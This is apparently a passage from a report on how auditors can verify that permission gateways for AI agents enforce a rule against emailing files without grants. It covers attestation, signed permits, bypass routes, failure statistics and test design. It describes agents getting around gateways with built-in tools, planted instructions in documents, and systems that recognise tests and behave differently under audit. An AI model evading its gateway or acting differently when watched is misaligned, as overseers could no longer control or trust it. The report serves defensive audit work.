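Many designs also run the program in a trusted execution environment, a region of memory that the processor isolates even from the operating system. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a successful check is evidence that the machine launched the approved software in a genuine trusted execution environment. This evidence covers only the launch, so an attacker could still exploit a flaw in the approved program while it runs.

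Sending a nonce is compatible with read-only access, because it changes no policy and the agent never receives it. The nonce shows when the hardware signed, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that the hardware may have collected the values much earlier. An attestation in June also can't show what the gateway ran in April. For that, the firm would have had to collect attestations in April, with nonces from an outsider, and even then it could have swapped the software between two of them. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, avoid that gap between attestations by producing a fresh one for every reply an agent gives.

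The auditor should also find out who runs the verifier. Birkholz and colleagues describe one arrangement in which the attester obtains a result from a verifier and shows it to others, as a traveller shows a passport. The verifier's owner sets the rules for accepting evidence, so if the firm is the owner, the result adds little to the firm's own assurance.

### Ways around the enforcement point

An attested gateway with the right policy has no effect on mail that doesn't pass through it. In Kodathala's tests, agents avoided a gateway by using their built-in tools. Kodathala describes three remedies, from weakest to strongest.

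The weakest remedy is a program that scans the harness's configuration and reports an error if the agent has both the gateway and built-in tools that do the same job. An auditor could run it on a copy of the settings. The scan covers only the settings on the day it runs, so Kodathala recommends repeating it whenever the software changes. A better remedy is to put the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, with no access to the host machine's files. The auditor can confirm this from the network rules if they cover every protocol and every machine on which the agent can start a program.

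Taking the agent's credentials away is stronger still. The gateway keeps the passwords, the agent refers to them by placeholder names, and the gateway fills them in only after it has allowed a call. A script that bypasses the gateway then has no password to give the mail system. To check this, the auditor needs the mail system's list of accepted credentials, with the dates each was issued and last used. The arrangement would fail if an old password still worked, or if the mail server accepted messages from any machine in the office without a password.

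The auditor also has to know what happens when the decision service stops responding. A gateway that fails closed refuses every call until the service returns, whereas one that fails open lets them all through. This may depend on a single setting or on a few lines of code that handle a timeout. Fatmi tested 200 timeouts and emergency stops, and the software refused or held the action every time. If a system is already in use, records from a real outage can show how its gateway fails. If the gateway delivered emails while the decision service was down, it failed open, but if nobody tried to send any, the records don't show whether it would have delivered them.

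### Checks in the harness, on another machine and at the service

The location of the check affects how much of this the auditor has to read.

| Where the check happens | Who can change the rules | How a call could avoid the check |
|---|---|---|
| In the harness | Anyone who can change the harness's files, possibly including the agent | The agent uses a tool or script that the harness doesn't check |
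| On another machine, which returns a decision | That machine's administrators | The harness never asks, or ignores the answer |
| At the service that carries out the action | The administrators of the service and the decision point | Another service can do the same thing, or someone signs a false permit |

Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, keeps its policy on a machine the agent has no credentials for, so an agent that follows a malicious instruction can't rewrite the rules. In tests with 15 language models, the gateway refused every dangerous call that reached it. Kodathala concedes that this follows almost directly from a policy that forbids those calls. The gateway also made the same decision whichever model sent the request, which is a more useful result.

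By default, the aiAuthZ gateway only returns a decision, and the harness has to enforce it, so the auditor has to examine both. In an optional mode, the gateway carries out the permitted call itself. The harness then matters much less to the audit, as long as it has no other route to the tool.

Fatmi goes further by having the tool itself reject any call without a signed permit. The permit contains a hash of the exact action and the policy version, and it expires. In tests, all 10,000 direct calls to a tool failed, as did all 10,000 attempts to reuse an old permit for a new action.

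Fatmi also reports 99.93 per cent coverage in normal operation, which is harder to reconcile with these figures. Fatmi defines coverage so that it falls below 100 per cent only if something executes without a valid permit. Taken literally, the figure means that about 7 in every 10,000 attempts did so. Fatmi attributes the shortfall to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test, but that doesn't explain why those attempts executed. An auditor given such a figure by an operator should ask for the records of those attempts.

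Approvals also differ in whether they can stop an action. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) proposes labelling each record to show this. One label means that the system could pause the action until someone approved it, and another means that the system received the evidence only afterwards. Such labels would make an operator's approval log much easier to interpret, although the auditor would still have to check that they were right.

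### Proofs in place of reading

Several proposals aim to spare the auditor much of this work by attaching a proof to each action, the simplest being a signed receipt. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a system in which the agent has no authority to carry out high-risk actions and must collect signed evidence for each one.

Under P-7, the agent would first request to send a certain file to a certain recipient, and a central hub would give the request a random identifier. The authorization server would sign a statement that alvarez had approved this recipient and this file, including the identifier and an expiry time. The hub would check the signature, apply the policy, and either send the email itself or issue a narrow permit. An auditor could later repeat all these checks with the server's public key. The signature proves that the server made the statement,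 but not that alvarez approved anything. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that if someone stole a signing key, the scheme could no longer guarantee the conditions certified with that key, which under P-7 would be alvarez's approval.

Whether an outsider can trust a signature depends on its type. Kodathala's receipts use a secret key that the user and the gateway share, so the gateway could have produced the user's part itself. Kodathala accepts that such a record wouldn't convince someone who distrusts the operator. A public-key signature can be made only with the private key, so the firm couldn't forge alvarez's approval unless it had his key.

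#### Attested checks

Jin and colleagues prove that a particular check ran. They wrap an agent in a program whose code is public, and this program applies a guardrail, a filter for unsafe or false replies, to whatever the agent produces. The hardware signs a measurement *m* of the wrapper, together with

d = Hash(x, r)

where *x* is the user's request and *r* is the reply. Anyone can compute the expected *m* from the public code and recalculate *d* from the request and the reply. The developer can keep the agent itself secret. In simulated attacks, verification failed as it should every time someone changed the guardrail's code, the signed document or the reply.

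The same method could work for P-7, with the email and its grant as *x* and the decision as *r*. An auditor could then verify that the approved check produced each recorded decision. An email that bypassed the check would have no proof, so the auditor would still have to compare the proofs with the gateway's deliveries, unless the mail system rejected any email without a proof.

Jin and colleagues caution that a proof is equally valid when the guardrail is wrong. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails they used, missed 46 per cent of the unsafe examples in their test. A developer can also study the public code to find inputs that get past the guardrail. The agent runs inside the same protected environment without being measured, so it might bypass the guardrail if it could execute commands there. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer load only prompts that contain no executable code,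 which would exclude many useful agents.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system for shared supercomputers that attests to an agent's behaviour instead of its code. Each job has a signed profile of the files, network addresses and tools that the agent may use. A monitor in the operating system records what the agent does and sends signed evidence to a central verifier, which also issues random challenges so that a machine can't delay its reports. With reports every second, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in the test after a median delay of less than a second.

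This evidence is closer to what an auditor wants because it concerns what the agent did while running. But an agent can send an email in a second. Li and colleagues also say that disguising an action cannot evade their constraints, yet the constraints alone detected only 75 per cent of attacks, and the system needed a list of known attack patterns to catch the rest. More importantly for an outside audit, they assume that whoever runs the computers is honest, so although AEGIS protects an operator from a hijacked agent, it doesn't protect an auditor if the operator is dishonest.

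#### What the proofs cost

Two other systems use hardware attestation. *KNOX* (2026) derives a manifest from an agent's plan and has the hardware attest to it, while *EnclaveX* (2026) attests to the processor and graphics chip that run a model.

| System | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Kodathala | At most 0.03 milliseconds per decision |
| Fatmi | Median of 2.24 milliseconds per decision |
| Jin and colleagues | 98 milliseconds per attestation, replies and guardrail checks 25 to 38 per cent slower, and a server at 18.5 times the hourly price |
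| *KNOX* | Less than 1 per cent of the cost of planning |
| *EnclaveX* | About 1.18 seconds per attestation, of which its own layer adds about 1.27 per cent |
| Salfeld-Nebgen | Not measured |

These figures aren't directly comparable. Kodathala's figure seems to leave out the network trip to the other machine, and Fatmi measured a prototype on a single workstation. Jin and colleagues report a price increase that is large in proportion but small in money, from about 1 cent to 19 cents an hour, because the protected environment needs a server with more memory. Neither that increase nor a tenth of a second per email is a serious obstacle for a firm that sends confidential files.

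A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for special hardware. It is a mathematical proof that a computation gave a certain result, and it can keep some of the inputs secret. The firm could prove that each email had a matching grant without showing the auditor the recipient or the file. Jin and colleagues say such proofs take too much computation to be practical, Wang leaves them for a future version, and Salfeld-Nebgen offers them as an option without testing one. But the objection about computation comes from work on proving properties of whole AI models. Checking P-7 only requires comparing a recipient, a hash and two times, so a proof for it might well be practical, though none of these papers measured how much computation it would take.

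The underlying technology is already widely used. Phones store fingerprint data in protected environments, cloud companies rent out such environments, and the FIDO standard for passwordless login uses remote attestation. Using the technology to prove that an agent obeyed its permissions is still limited to prototypes and small demonstrations, such as the chatbot that Jin and colleagues ran on Telegram. An auditor in 2026 will therefore probably have to rely mainly on code, hashes, network rules and records of changes.

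### Whether attestation only moves the trust

Attestation replaces trust in the firm with trust in the company that made the hardware and in whoever chose what to measure. Having to trust the hardware company is the less serious problem.

Anyone who steals the manufacturer's keys can forge evidence for any machine that depends on them. But a chip maker has little reason to help one firm hide an email to the press, and a forgery would put its business at risk. Moving trust from an interested party to a fairly disinterested one therefore improves the audit, unless both are the same company. Jin and colleagues rely on AWS to measure the code correctly, which would not help in an audit of an agent that AWS runs for itself.

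A more practical worry is that someone who holds a device can attack it in ways that a remote attacker can't. Birkholz and colleagues warn of this and suggest trusting machines on one's own premises more than those that other people own. In an audit, the machine usually belongs to the party under suspicion. Renting the server from a cloud company helps, because the audited firm's staff never touch it.

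Choosing what to measure is the more serious problem, because no hardware can correct a bad choice. If the firm supplies the reference hash, a valid attestation shows only that the firm ran the program it had chosen. The auditor should calculate the hash from source code that someone independent has reviewed and built. The measurement, or the signed record of each decision, must also include every setting that can change the outcome. Otherwise a gateway could run the reviewed program with the correct text of P-7, pass every attestation, and still deliver the forbidden email because its policy engine was in log-only mode.

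## What an auditor cannot learn without acting on the system

Suppose that by April the firm's gateway is meant to refuse any external email whose attachment has no grant. The document agent sends 400 external emails with attachments that month, and the auditor finds a matching grant for every one. This supports the claim that April's emails met P-7. It is weak evidence for the firm's other claim, that the gateway would have refused an email without a grant, because the agent never tried to send one.

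### The argument from untriggered controls

The auditor's difficulty can be put as an argument with two premises.

1. A control that nothing triggered leaves the same records whether or not it works.
2. An auditor who can only read sees only what was triggered.
3. Therefore, reading alone cannot show that an untriggered control works.

The agent attempted no email without a grant in April, so the logs would be identical if a programming error had made the gateway's check approve everything. A sound rule that uses only the logs must therefore return "undecidable" on whether the gateway would have blocked such an email. This argument applies the same-records lemma, which Zhao and colleagues stated for claims about an agent's actions, but which also works for claims about what a gateway would have done.

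The first premise is nearly right, but it holds only for faults that make no difference while every request is legitimate, such as a comparison that always returns true. Other faults can leave evidence, and a crashed program usually leaves error messages. A working gateway also checks the emails it lets through, and it may query the authorization server about each grant. If the server logged 400 such queries in April, the check was probably running, but the queries don't show that the gateway would have acted on a negative answer.

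The second premise is false as stated, because an auditor can also read code and settings, which apply even to emails that nobody has sent. A solver can prove that the policy refuses every email without a grant, and attestation can help show that the gateway is running the reviewed code. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) exhaustively checks deny rules, written by a person or by language models, against the grants they are supposed to constrain. Reading therefore covers more of the possible requests than testing does.

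Records of activity can't show that a control works if it was never triggered, but code and settings can justify a prediction that it does. For a short rule in a simple gateway, the prediction is probably right. It can still be wrong if the auditor overlooks something, such as a library function that treats an empty list of grants as a match, or a mail route missing from the network diagram. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises operators to inspect the authority of the running process instead of relying on the diagram, and to record, for each destructive action, the observation that shows whether the system permits or refuses it.

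If a language model decides whether to approve requests, nobody can work out its decisions by reading its code or weights. The auditor needs to see how it responds to actual requests.

Testing can also miss faults that reading would catch. *KedgeFlow* (2026) reports twelve tests of a system that ties an agent's authority to one exact action. Under a deliberately permissive policy, enforcement worked as intended, but an undesirable action obtained valid authority and went ahead because the policy allowed it.

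### How much a refusal proves

If the agent did attempt some forbidden emails in April, the auditor can put a number on the evidence. Suppose that each forbidden request has the same probability *p* of getting through, independently of the others. The probability that the gateway refuses all *n* of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 per cent:

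(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Forbidden requests, all refused | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | No bound |
| 1 | 95% |
| 12 | 22.1% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Without forbidden requests, an auditor cannot put a bound on the gateway's failure rate, because even a gateway that lets everything through would show no failures. The formula doesn't count legitimate emails, so even 400,000 of them would give no bound.

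The auditor has to count forbidden requests, which may not be the same as counting refusals. If the auditor takes *n* from the refusals in the gateway's log, a gateway that stopped 60 forbidden emails and let 40 through would appear to have stopped every forbidden email. The auditor can avoid this by identifying forbidden requests independently of the gateway's decisions, for example by checking the emails the harness attempted and those the gateway delivered against the log of grants.

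The formula also assumes that the requests are independent. An ordinary rule gives the same answer to the same request every time, so sending one forbidden email 300 times counts as one test. The failure rate of such a rule is the share of requests it wrongly allows from some larger set of forbidden requests. A bound of 1 per cent is valid only if the 300 requests are a random sample from that set.

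### Why logged attempts are a poor sample

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains that an auditor needs a model of how the evidence arises. It treats an audit as a hypothesis test, whose error rates are undefined without assumptions about, for example, the distribution of the inputs.

The attempts in the firm's log come from the agent's ordinary work. All 300 might be the same mistake, such as sending a weekly report to an accountant whose grant has expired, but an attacker who plants instructions in a document would look for requests that the gateway handles badly. The attempts may also depend on one another, since an agent that is refused may reword the request and try again. If the agent finds a route around the gateway, the gateway won't log the attempt.

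Suppose 90 per cent of the attempts that matter are plain emails without a grant, and 10 per cent hide the file inside a calendar invitation. The log contains 300 plain attempts, all refused, so the upper bound on the failure rate for plain emails is about 1 per cent. If the gateway never inspects invitations, the overall failure rate is at least 10 per cent. The auditor should give a separate bound for each kind of attempt, and state that there is no bound for kinds that nobody tried.

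New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. Cen and Alur explain that the auditor may use test data only if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result. That is reasonable for hiring, where the law addresses the effect on real applicants. But an auditor of a permission system should usually prefer invented test cases to historical data, because the most dangerous requests may be rare or may not have happened yet.

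### Whether query access is the minimum

Cen and Alur argue that an auditor must at least be able to query the system for an audit to be informative. They compare four things an auditor of an AI model might receive: the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its structure without the trained weights) and the trained model itself. The first three don't determine how the model behaves, because the same data, procedure or skeleton can produce many different models. Access to the trained model avoids this problem, and the weakest form of that access is black-box access, which allows only queries.

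They also give practical reasons for black-box access. It reveals few trade secrets, the same tests work on differently built models, and the auditor can try situations that have not yet arisen. They accept that it isn't always enough. For instance, it can't reveal the developers' intentions.

An auditor with read-only access cannot try new situations to see how an untriggered control responds. But the main argument applies only partly to permission systems. If a policy engine applies ordinary rules, an auditor with the code, the policy and all the relevant inputs can work out its answer without a query. The argument applies fully to a classifier that approves calls, because its behaviour is as hard to predict from its instructions as a model's is from its training data.

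A read-only auditor may already be able to query part of the system. Simulators and access reviews give black-box access to the permission decision, or to a copy of the logic behind it. They don't show whether the gateway enforces the decision. Somebody has to attempt a forbidden action to find that out.

Permission systems differ most from models in the harm that testing them can cause. An auditor can ask a hiring model to score an invented applicant without affecting anyone's job, but an auditor who tests a gateway by trying to send a client's file to a stranger will expose the file if the gateway is broken. Cen and Alur's minimum is therefore reasonable for the decision point, where an operator has little excuse for refusing it. There is an equally strong case for testing the enforcement point, but with safer methods than unrestricted write access.

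Cen and Alur also show that the auditor's starting presumption determines who has to produce evidence. If the auditor presumes that the system complies, the operator has no incentive to hand over more than it must. If the auditor presumes that it doesn't comply, the operator has to supply enough evidence to overturn that presumption. If there were no forbidden requests in April, that month's log can't overturn either presumption about the gateway. A customer should therefore ask the auditor to presume that an important control doesn't work until the operator shows that it does.

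### How auditors test controls

Financial auditors have long distinguished a control's design from its operation. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies, sets out the distinction in its auditing standard *AS 2201*. A control is well designed if it would prevent or detect significant errors when competent people operate it as prescribed. It operates effectively if in practice it works as designed.

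The standard ranks four methods by the amount of evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most.

| Method | Example for P-7 | Possible with read-only access? |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask an administrator whether the gateway refuses emails without a grant | Yes |
| Observation | Watch the gateway process a morning's email | Yes |
| Inspection | Read the gateway's settings, code and logs | Yes |
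| Reperformance | Carry out the check again and compare the result | For recorded decisions, yes; for a new forbidden email on the live gateway, no |

Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. Reperformance produces the most evidence, and a read-only auditor can do one form of it by re-evaluating recorded requests. But this covers only requests that somebody made, so the auditor can't use it to test a control that was never triggered.

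According to the PCAOB, it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control doesn't work than that it does. The PCAOB also judges a weakness by whether there is a reasonable possibility that the control will miss an error, even if no error has occurred. An auditor who finds that the gateway was in log-only mode throughout April can therefore report a serious weakness even though every email had a grant. Reading can show that an untriggered control was broken with more certainty than it can show that one worked.

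The PCAOB generally expects automated controls to carry less risk than ones that depend on a person, if the company's general IT controls are effective. This suggests that an auditor could test a fixed rule efficiently by having someone try each kind of forbidden request once, then reading the change records to check that nobody altered the gateway during the period. The auditor would probably learn more this way than from hundreds of similar attempts.

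#### SOC 2 reports

Customers of software companies often rely on a SOC 2 report, in which independent accountants assess a company's controls over areas such as security. A Type 1 report covers how the controls are designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, and includes the accountants' tests and results.

METR commissioned a Type 1 report on the platform where it runs its AI evaluations. In METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025), the accountants conclude that the controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025. They say the design would achieve its purpose "if its controls operated effectively as of that date", but they express no opinion on whether the controls did so. A Type 1 report on the firm's gateway would have the same limit, so it would give a customer no evidence that the gateway refuses anything.

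A Type 2 report goes further but still depends on what happened during the period it covers. In an example from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the auditor samples employees who left during that period and confirms that the company removed their access. If nobody left, the auditor has nothing to sample.

minware sells software that measures the productivity of programming teams, and its *SOC 2 Type II Report* (2025) covers the year to 30 September 2025. The accountants didn't test the operation of certain controls under the criterion about removing data from equipment before disposal, because nothing that year called for their use.

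The accountants disclosed this in a separate paragraph, which is the right way to handle an untriggered control. But in the opinion that follows, they state that the controls in the company's description operated effectively throughout the period, and they don't repeat the exception. A customer who read only the opinion could miss it. An auditor of the firm's gateway should name the untriggered controls in the conclusion.

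### Substitutes for write access

An auditor without write access can still get some of the evidence that direct tests would give. The four methods below differ in which part of the system they test and whom the auditor must trust.

| Method | What it restores | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Invented requests run against an exported policy | Answers about requests that nobody has made | That the live system uses this policy and obeys its answers |
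| Tests chosen by the auditor and run by the operator | A test of enforcement on the live system | That staff ran every test as written and reported every result |
| A staging copy of the system | Freedom to try dangerous requests and cause faults | That the copy matches the live system in every way that matters |
| Test requests planted by a third party | A live test that the operator doesn't expect | That the third party reports accurately and warned nobody |

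#### Invented requests and an exported policy

The auditor can write a thousand imaginary emails with missing, expired or mismatched grants and run them through a separate copy of the policy engine. This puts nothing at risk and needs no help from the operator after the export. *Policy Cards* (2025) describes a variant in which a test harness reads the same policy file as the live system. The harness injects synthetic inputs and checks that the enforcement engine correctly allows, denies or escalates each one and captures the required evidence.

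Sharing the file removes the risk of testing an outdated export. But the test doesn't involve the live gateway, so it can't show whether the gateway applies the policy or whether every email passes through the gateway.

#### Tests that the operator runs

The auditor can ask the firm's staff to send forbidden emails through the live gateway. The auditor chooses the contents, and should use a harmless file and an address the auditor owns, so that nothing leaks if the gateway fails. Putting a different random code in each email makes each one easy to find in the logs.

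If a test email arrives in the auditor's mailbox, the control failed, and the firm can't hide the failure. If no email arrives, the gateway may have refused it, or the staff may never have sent it, so the auditor also needs a record of the refusal, preferably one that the people running the test can't edit. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) sketches a test in which an agent acting for a user in finance searches for salary data, and the only document available belongs to human resources. The test passes only if the search doesn't return the document and the log contains the refusal.

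The more competent and objective a company's own staff are, the more the PCAOB lets auditors rely on their tests. Auditors should not use the work of people with little objectivity, however competent they are. That rule would probably exclude the gateway's administrators, who would be testing their own work, but might not exclude the firm's internal auditors. As the risk associated with a control increases, so does the need for the outside auditor to test it directly. For a gateway that protects clients' confidential files, the auditor should at least watch the tests.

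#### A staging copy

A staging system is a separate copy that a firm uses for testing. The auditor can send it thousands of forbidden requests, or shut down its decision service to see whether the gateway fails open, without endangering real clients. This gives the auditor write access to the staging system, but not to the system under audit.

*KedgeFlow* suggests what such tests might include. Its tests included altered signatures, permits meant for another recipient, and direct calls without any authority, and the test system refused them all. Callers who tried to bypass the gateway also failed because they lacked the right credentials or certificate. The tests ran in a minimal harness rather than the shipped service, so they are evidence about the design but don't show that a particular installation works.

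The auditor has to compare the program hashes, policies, enforcement modes and network rules of the staging and live systems before applying a staging result to the live one. Some differences are unavoidable. A safe copy can't hold credentials that work on the live mail server, so testing it won't show that an old password still works there. Staging is therefore better for studying how the gateway behaves than for finding routes around it.

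#### Planted requests

Cen and Alur mention "sock puppet" audits, in which researchers use software to impersonate users of an online platform and study how its algorithm treats them. Similarly, a customer of the firm could send the document agent a harmless file containing an instruction to forward that file to an outside address the customer secretly controls. The auditor would later compare the customer's record of the test with the firm's logs.

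This method tests more of the system than the others because the request reaches the agent in the ordinary way. If the agent ignores the instruction, however, the result reflects well on the agent but leaves the gateway untested. A customer in dispute with the firm might also misreport what happened, so the auditor should look for a matching delivery in the gateway's log.

The firm has to agree to such tests in advance, because unauthorised tests could be illegal, but it does not have to agree to their dates. The contract should also state who decides to send them. If the auditor orders a planted email, the agent receives something it otherwise would not have, and the audit is no longer strictly read-only. The audit remains read-only if the auditor just reads the results of a customer's regular tests.

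For P-7, an auditor could sensibly run a large set of invented requests against the exported policy to find mistakes in the rule, then send a smaller number of live tests to the auditor's mailbox to see whether the gateway enforces it. Planted requests seem worth the extra trouble mainly when the customer has reason to suspect that the firm would prepare for an announced test.

### When the system recognises the test

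Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. The case covered about 590,000 vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The cars passed their tests, but in normal driving they emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

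The EPA issued its first notice of violation in September 2015, several years after the first of these cars went on sale. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators uncovered the software after independent analysis. More laboratory tests would not have helped. If 300 cars had passed in the laboratory, the bound of about 1 per cent would have applied only to failures there, not to failures on the road.

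Cen and Alur use the American car industry as a model for AI audits and compare black-box access to crash-testing a car. They write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how an AI system would behave in practice. The Volkswagen case shows that this isn't true of software that can tell a test from ordinary use. They do list the problem as a question for future work, mentioning the need to ensure that the evidence reflects the deployed system.

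A permission system could detect a test from the name of the staging server, the account that sends the email, the auditor's domain or an announced date. This needn't involve fraud. An administrator who knows tests are coming might switch the gateway from log-only to enforcing mode for the week. Another might block the auditor's domain as suspicious, and the gateway would then refuse the test emails for the wrong reason.

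The auditor can make this less likely by testing at random times and using addresses the firm hasn't seen before. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them. The auditor should also compare the gateway's settings before, during and after the tests, and check that each refusal cites the missing grant.

If ordinary software treats tests differently, its code or settings must contain a condition that separates them from normal use. By reading the code and settings, an auditor can look for this condition directly, which further testing doesn't allow. It might depend on a test account, a server name or a date. If a language model makes the decisions, there may be no such condition to find, so the auditor has to make the tests as hard as possible to tell from ordinary requests.
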